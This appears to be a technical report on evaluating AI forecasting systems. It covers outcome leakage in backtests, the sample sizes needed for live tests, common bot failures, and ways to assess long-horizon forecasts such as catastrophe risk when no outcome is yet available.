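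- A known cutoff: legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while remembered outcomes stop at the cutoff. A sudden drop in accuracy between questions decided just before and just after that date suggests leakage.
- A clean comparison: the builder finds a similar model that can't have seen any of the outcomes, measures how its accuracy changes over the same dates, and subtracts that change from the tested model's. A much weaker model is a poor choice because it may not benefit from recent knowledge in the same way.

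The second approach was to compare GPT-5.5's backtested forecasts with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), although only 60 of the questions fell before that date. A comparison with models from other developers showed a drop of only 0.034, which wasn't significant. The same comparison showed no significant drop at the cutoffs of three other leading models, but it could easily have missed leakage of less than 0.05, and 0.05 is far more than most pooling methods gain.

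#### A faint memory is enough

Even partial leakage of the outcome can distort a model's score. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome. The error is then (1 − w) times the original error, and the Brier score is (1 − w)² times the original score. If the leak-free forecast is 40% and the event happened, moving halfway to the outcome gives 70%, and the score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement.

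Zhang and Stadie also planted leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents that were the same except that only one copy's set stated the outcomes. A single document stating the outcome improved the score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The effect was largest on the questions that the copy trained without the outcomes got most wrong.

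### Telling a model to forget

Instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not appear to work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models on 477 Metaculus questions. The models scored about 0.11 on questions decided before their cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones (lower is better). Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243.

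Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of their gap. It closed much more of the gap on business questions (91%) than on political ones (33%), perhaps because major political events get so much coverage.

Asking for written reasoning didn't solve the leakage problem. Models trained specifically to reason kept a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067), even though 98.8% of their explanations contained no forbidden information. A builder therefore can't rule out leakage by reading the explanations.

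*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also finds that models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before a cutoff. It instead proposes a program that splits the reasoning into separate claims, checks the date of each and bases the forecast only on those that pass. This should catch more leaks than an instruction does, but remembered outcomes could still influence which permitted claims the model writes down.

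The safest test uses questions decided after the models' release dates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the cutoffs developers publish are guidance for users, not guarantees. Data from later training stages may be newer than the stated cutoff.

### Leakage through search

A model with no memory of an outcome can still find it online. Many backtests try to prevent this by limiting web searches to pages from before a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) set this filter to the day each of some 390 Metaculus questions opened and collected about 100 pages per question. An AI judge then checked the pages for information from after that day.

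| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave a major clue or the answer | 71% | 81% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

The pages leaked later information in four main ways. A missile database published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. A box of related stories beside a 2016 article included a missile launch in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but included Finland's joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of US–Iran conflict running to 2025 listed no war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether one would start by 2024.

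On 93 questions with at least one page that gave a major clue or the answer, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only the revealing pages. An ordinary backtest would mix a few revealing pages with many clean ones, so its scores might improve less.

Removing pages that reveal later events doesn't fully fix a backtest, because today's search engines also use later information to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead, but they didn't test this, and the search would still need a ranking method that doesn't rely on later events.

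The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a 2025 backtest includes the question as already decided, the answer must be No. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had been decided early in this way. A builder can avoid the problem by using only questions whose deadlines have passed.

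### The dispute over backtests

Several 2024 papers reported that language models matched or beat human crowds. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* called such claims misleading, and disclosed that the company's own business would suffer if simple systems could forecast that well.

In its May 2026 review of the field, Metaculus likewise distrusted claims of parity with superforecasters that rested on backtests. It considered the claim for the AIA Forecaster the most careful. That system scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, and its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Even at that rate, a system that reads 60 results per question would encounter about one leak on average, and a few leaked answers could account for the 0.003 difference. The developers also ran a live test against market prices,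 but said that its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

Bots have since come close to matching the Pros in live tests, with the bot team 0.26 points behind in Wilson's summer 2026 analysis. This doesn't show that the earlier backtests were right, because the best bots were still clearly losing to the Pros in live tests in mid-2025, and the 2026 bots use newer models.

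Backtests are still useful for rejecting bad designs quickly. Metaculus cites several bots that did well live after their developers relied on strict backtests, though developers who don't backtest have also stayed competitive. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers faster live results through MiniBench, a small bot tournament that runs every two weeks. More than half of the developers Metaculus surveyed found it useful for improving their bots.

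### How many questions a test needs

The spring 2026 FutureEval results can be used to estimate how large a live test has to be. The bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros on 99 questions, with a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points. That implies a standard error of about 1.8 points (3.6 / 1.98) and a standard deviation of about 18 points per question (1.8 × √99).

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

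n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

questions, where s is the standard deviation of the score differences. For a gap of 1.25 points, that is about 1,650 questions. With about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting them would take more than five years.

The standard deviation can also vary a lot. In the second quarter of 2025, the interval on 93 questions was much wider, which implies a standard deviation of about 42.

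| True gap | Questions needed, s = 18 | Questions needed, s = 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 26 | 140 |
| 5 points | 100 | 550 |
| 2.5 points | 410 | 2,200 |
| 1.25 points | 1,650 | 8,800 |

The smallest numbers are too low because the formula assumes that no single question dominates the average. One 80-point loss moves the average of 99 questions by 0.8 points, which is nearly two thirds of the gap in spring.

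Comparing two versions of the same system takes fewer questions because they usually make similar forecasts. If the difference between their scores on each question has a standard deviation of 6 points, about 180 questions are enough to detect an average difference of 1.25 points. A builder can estimate the standard deviation from the first 50 questions and then decide whether the full test is practical.

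#### Related questions count for less

These calculations treat every question as a separate test. Ten questions about the same election are closer to one test, because a forecaster who misjudges the national mood will probably do badly on all ten. The formula for the effective number of forecasters works here too. If n questions come in groups of m, and score differences within a group have correlation r, they count as

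n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred questions in groups of ten count as only 27.

Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in its bot tournament. In spring, removing these weights would have left the same ten bots on the team. Zhang and Stadie account for related questions by resampling. They group questions by source and month, repeatedly draw whole groups at random, and recalculate the result each time to see how much it varies. A builder should also put repeated forecasts of the same question in one group.

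When a benchmark's questions are related, a system can also get a high score by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark about US politics in 2025, with forecasts made in 2023, when the presidential election looked like a coin toss. A system that bases every forecast on the assumption that one candidate will win has a 50% chance of an excellent score. A calibrated system is more accurate on average but less likely to finish first. A builder can check for this by removing each group of related questions in turn and seeing whether the system keeps its lead.

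### Common failures and how to catch them

An average score can hide a serious fault for months, so it's worth keeping a record of every member's forecast, sources and model version. Two thirds of the prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey reviewed their bots' output by hand.

#### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

If every member gives 95% to the same wrong answer, the forecasts contain no sign of the error. The builder can collect all the live questions on which every member gave the same answer at least 90%, and count how often that answer was wrong. This takes time because many questions are needed: even with no misses in 30, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. For important questions, the builder can also check whether the members all relied on the same page, and have another model look for evidence against the answer without seeing their forecasts.

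#### Wrong units or dates

nostreambot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake with units, according to its developer. If the program that prepares the question drops the word "thousand", every member will make the same mistake, and neither a median nor a discussion between them is likely to correct it. The members will probably agree closely on a number far from the latest published figure. A simple program can compare each forecast with that figure and hold back any that differs by more than, say, a factor of five. Each model should also take the unit and deadline from the original question, not from a summary.

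The same bot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions, so an alarm for missing forecasts is worth having too.

#### Open questions read as settled

Bots sometimes treat an open question as already decided and submit a near-certain forecast. Metaculus's standard prompt guards against this by stating that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied". For any forecast above 97% or below 3%, the builder can require the model to name any deciding event and its date. The program should reject the forecast if that event happened before the question's period began. Backtests are a poor way to find this failure, because a model that discovers the real outcome gets an excellent score.

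#### Copying market prices

Forecasts that follow the market almost exactly may contain no independent judgment. To check, the builder can run the system with and without the market price, then score both sets of forecasts and the price itself. The builder can also show the system a false price on a few practice questions. If a price 20 percentage points too high raises the forecast by nearly 20 points, the system is mostly copying the price.

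Hiding the market price on the question page may not keep human forecasts from a model, because news articles quote market odds and the training data may also contain human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question about whether AI would earn at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023.

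#### A model update that makes past weights obsolete

When a developer changes a model, the fitted weights and value of *a* may no longer suit it, but this may take months to show up in the scores. A change in the forecasts can be visible at once. The builder can save about 50 questions with their news digests, rerun them every week, and compare the new forecasts with the old ones. Because the questions and news stay the same, a change larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the model or the program. The builder should measure only how far the forecasts moved, not whether they became more accurate, because a newer model may have learned the outcomes in training.

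Keeping an old model forever isn't a solution either. Metaculus cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, where models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models current articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

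## Judgments that no outcome will score soon

A builder using tournament methods needs known outcomes to pick the best forecasters, set their weights and fit the extremizing factor. But nobody will know for decades whether a catastrophe happens by 2100. A conditional question (if X happens, how likely is Y?) has no outcome unless X happens. When a panel of models judges the quality of an essay or a legal argument, there may be no later event to check the verdict against.

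In these cases a builder can still take the plain median of the forecasts without extremizing it. Researchers have also proposed several substitutes for an outcome, but all of them have trouble with errors that the whole panel shares.

### Four models on the risk of catastrophe

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), introduced a panel of four models that forecasts catastrophes, meaning events that kill at least 10% of the world's population. According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), every model does its own web research each week and submits probabilities with short reasons, and FRI takes the unweighted median. FRI had put similar questions to a panel of human experts in spring 2026.

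| Catastrophe | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

FRI picked the models for their scores on an index of general ability, not for their forecasting records. At launch, two came from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5), so the panel may contain little independent judgment.

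The models did disagree about AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. Opus 5 gave the lowest probability, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The median was 6%, which is the average of the middle two forecasts, so the other two models must each have answered between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, with Opus 5 well below them. Even in 2050 it may be hard to tell which forecast was right, because if no such catastrophe has happened, that outcome will favour the 1.5% forecast over the 6% median by a ratio of only 0.985 to 0.94, or 1.05 to 1.

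### Records on short questions

When forecasts can't be scored soon, we could rely on the models that did best on questions with known outcomes, but their skill may not carry over to questions about 2100. Wilson found that the best bots are now about level with Metaculus's Pros on questions with known outcomes. For a question about next month, though, a bot can look up recent figures and often a market price, and it has much less to look up for a question about 2100.

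Choosing a model by its general record can even lead to the wrong choice. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models gave worse probability distributions for quantities that grow faster than linearly and may suddenly change course, as in epidemics and financial markets. The pattern appeared in a simulated world, so leaked outcomes can't explain it.

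There is little evidence on how well people forecast over long horizons. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The technical predictions held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not. According to the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters in FRI's tournament on existential risk gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while specialists gave 24.6%. This comparison leaves out advances that didn't happen, so it favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. The two groups also disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, with a median of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for specialists. Structured debate hardly brought them closer.

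In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that better methods may improve only those forecasts that look one to five years ahead, but they argue that even this would be very valuable.

Questions that resolve soon can reveal some of the errors that models share, but only those that affect forecasts on such questions. If every model has learned from the same speculative writing about catastrophes, any errors this causes won't show up in their forecasts of car deliveries.

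### Agreement with a skilled panel

Reciprocal scoring scores forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams that have no contact. Each person tries to predict the other team's median and earns more the closer they get. Since they expect the other team to work hard and forecast well, their best strategy is usually to try to work out the true answer.

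The method could also reward laziness. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if all three choose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too to match her.

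Karger and colleagues first tested the method on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third was entered in a lottery. The median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average (lower is better). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03). The superforecasters scored −0.87 on the first measure, better than all three groups, so their forecasts were a good target to match.

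The second test had no such guarantee. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. The forecasters' combined median for US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. If both teams' forecasts were equally low, reciprocal scoring would have given both teams high marks for these totals.

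#### How the method rewards a shared mistake

The theory behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's information equals the truth plus independent noise. Suppose instead that a dam has a 20% chance of failing by 2060, but a widely copied article misquotes the engineers and implies 5%. Nine models that learned from the article answer 5%, and a tenth that read the engineers' study answers 20%. The table shows each answer's squared distance from the panel's median of 5% and its expected Brier score in 2060. Lower is better in both columns.

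| Forecast | Distance from the panel, squared | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.0225 | 0.1600 |

The tenth model's penalty for disagreeing exactly equals its expected advantage in accuracy. A builder who weighted models by how much they agree with the others would cut the weight of the only model with the right answer. Splitting the models into two teams doesn't help if both teams learned from the article, because they would repeat its mistake and agree even without communicating.

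The choice of panel matters just as much for FRI's forecasts. Opus 5's 2050 forecast of AI-caused catastrophe would score worst if we compared each model with the median of the other three, but best if we compared the models with the human experts' forecast of 2%.

### Answers more popular than people expect

A majority vote can miss a correct answer that only a few people know. Many Americans think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because they know it is a large and historic city, and they outvote those who know the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, therefore ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

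Suppose 60% of people would say Yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know these percentages but aren't sure which case is true will predict a Yes vote in between, such as 75%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual vote is 60% Yes, and No, the correct answer, is more popular than expected.

Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general-knowledge questions. The method also helped with art prices. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person.

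The method can correct the forecast for the dam. When asked whether the chance of failure is above 10%, nine of the ten models answer No and predict that everyone will agree. The tenth answers Yes but takes the article into account and predicts that only 10% will answer Yes. The average prediction is then 1% Yes and the actual vote is 10%, which makes Yes the surprisingly popular answer. But if the tenth model has also learned from the article, all ten answer No and predict that everyone will, so the method doesn't correct the mistake. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't overcome misleading evidence.

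With so small a panel, the method could also give the wrong answer because one model misread the question and said Yes. Prelec and colleagues' guarantee assumes a large crowd. And the method produces an answer rather than a probability, so a builder would have to ask about several thresholds to get a rough forecast.

### Checks for consistency

A builder can check a forecast for consistency without waiting for the outcome. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. An event can't be more likely by 2050 than by 2100, and an AI-caused catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. The FRI panel's published medians pass the last two checks, and so do the experts' figures, which are about a third to a half as high. At least one set must be far off, but these checks can't show which.

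Gorbett and colleagues worked out how much such checks can reveal about shared errors. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. Suppose that in 100 pairs, both models accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those cases both also accept the true one. The check proves that the models share at least 6 errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one model accepted only the false claim and so didn't contradict itself.

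When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, double contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' answers. Classifiers trained on both claims in each pair rarely contradicted themselves, so double contradictions could miss nearly all their shared errors. A builder who trains a system to be consistent therefore can't treat its consistency as evidence that it is right. In the dam example, a model that gives a 5% chance of failure and a 95% chance of survival passes the consistency check even if those probabilities are wrong.

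### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are a useful test case because researchers can compare their verdicts with an answer key. In Kohli's study, nine models were equivalent to only about two independent voters. The study also had the models choose the better of two responses to a prompt, a task close to judging quality. The panel was right on 92.7% of 1,000 items, compared with 95.5% for the best single model.

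Agreement between the judges was informative, but much less than it would have been if their errors had been independent. In the main dataset, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time.

Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%, and it requires an answer key. Another method needs no answer key because it estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, but it lowered accuracy to 70.7%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

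In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without web access. A majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answers but voting can't recover them.

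The 98.4% is weak evidence for that. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions. The vote did worse than the best model but better than 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was 0.746, so voting was much better than picking a model at random. Some of the hardest questions depended on documents the models had not received or on rulings that came after their training, so not every shared failure was a shared misconception.

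#### From multiple choice to probabilities

Multiple-choice tests can help rank models and show whether they fail on the same questions. In the Colombian study, the models' ranking on multiple-choice questions closely matched their ranking on written answers (a correlation of 0.94). But no model's written answers scored above about 0.45 for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to how reliable the models would be in ordinary use.

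These tests don't measure calibration, because a model that is 51% sure of the right option gets the same mark as one that is 99% sure. Votes also lose the differences in probability that matter most for rare events. All four models in FRI's panel would vote No on an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, whether they gave it 1.5% or 7.5%.

Averaging probabilities may also help more than voting, because opposite errors can cancel. Kohli's and Manrique's results are a good reason to expect shared errors in a forecasting panel, but they don't show how much the panel's average would improve on its members' forecasts.

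### Conditional and causal questions

In FRI's panel, each model also forecasts how capable the best AI will be in six months, and then how risky the world would be if progress were faster or slower. When the models assumed progress at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters on a similar question. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities.

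Conditional forecasts allow another consistency check, because

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y if X) + P(not X) × P(Y if not X)

A forecaster who puts a risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if X happens can't consistently think X is more than 20% likely. If X were 50% likely, it alone would contribute 0.75%, which is more than the overall 0.3%. This consistency check works only on forecasts from a single person or model, because a group's median forecasts can be inconsistent even when each member's forecasts are consistent.

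Even a consistent conditional forecast may not answer a decision-maker's question. Karger and colleagues give the example of a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths if there is a mandate while believing that it saves lives. In their COVID-19 study, they asked forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately and that nothing else changed.

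Alexander describes another approach, in which a model forecasts every combination of background conditions and then compares cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to work through but manageable for a model. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

The experts Alexander consulted expect AI systems to overcome their weakness on conditional questions gradually. FRI is preparing a new benchmark and is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing, and play on many times, then compare a model's forecast with the actual effect of the change. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the real world, but the test may still show how much accuracy a model loses moving from ordinary questions to causal ones.
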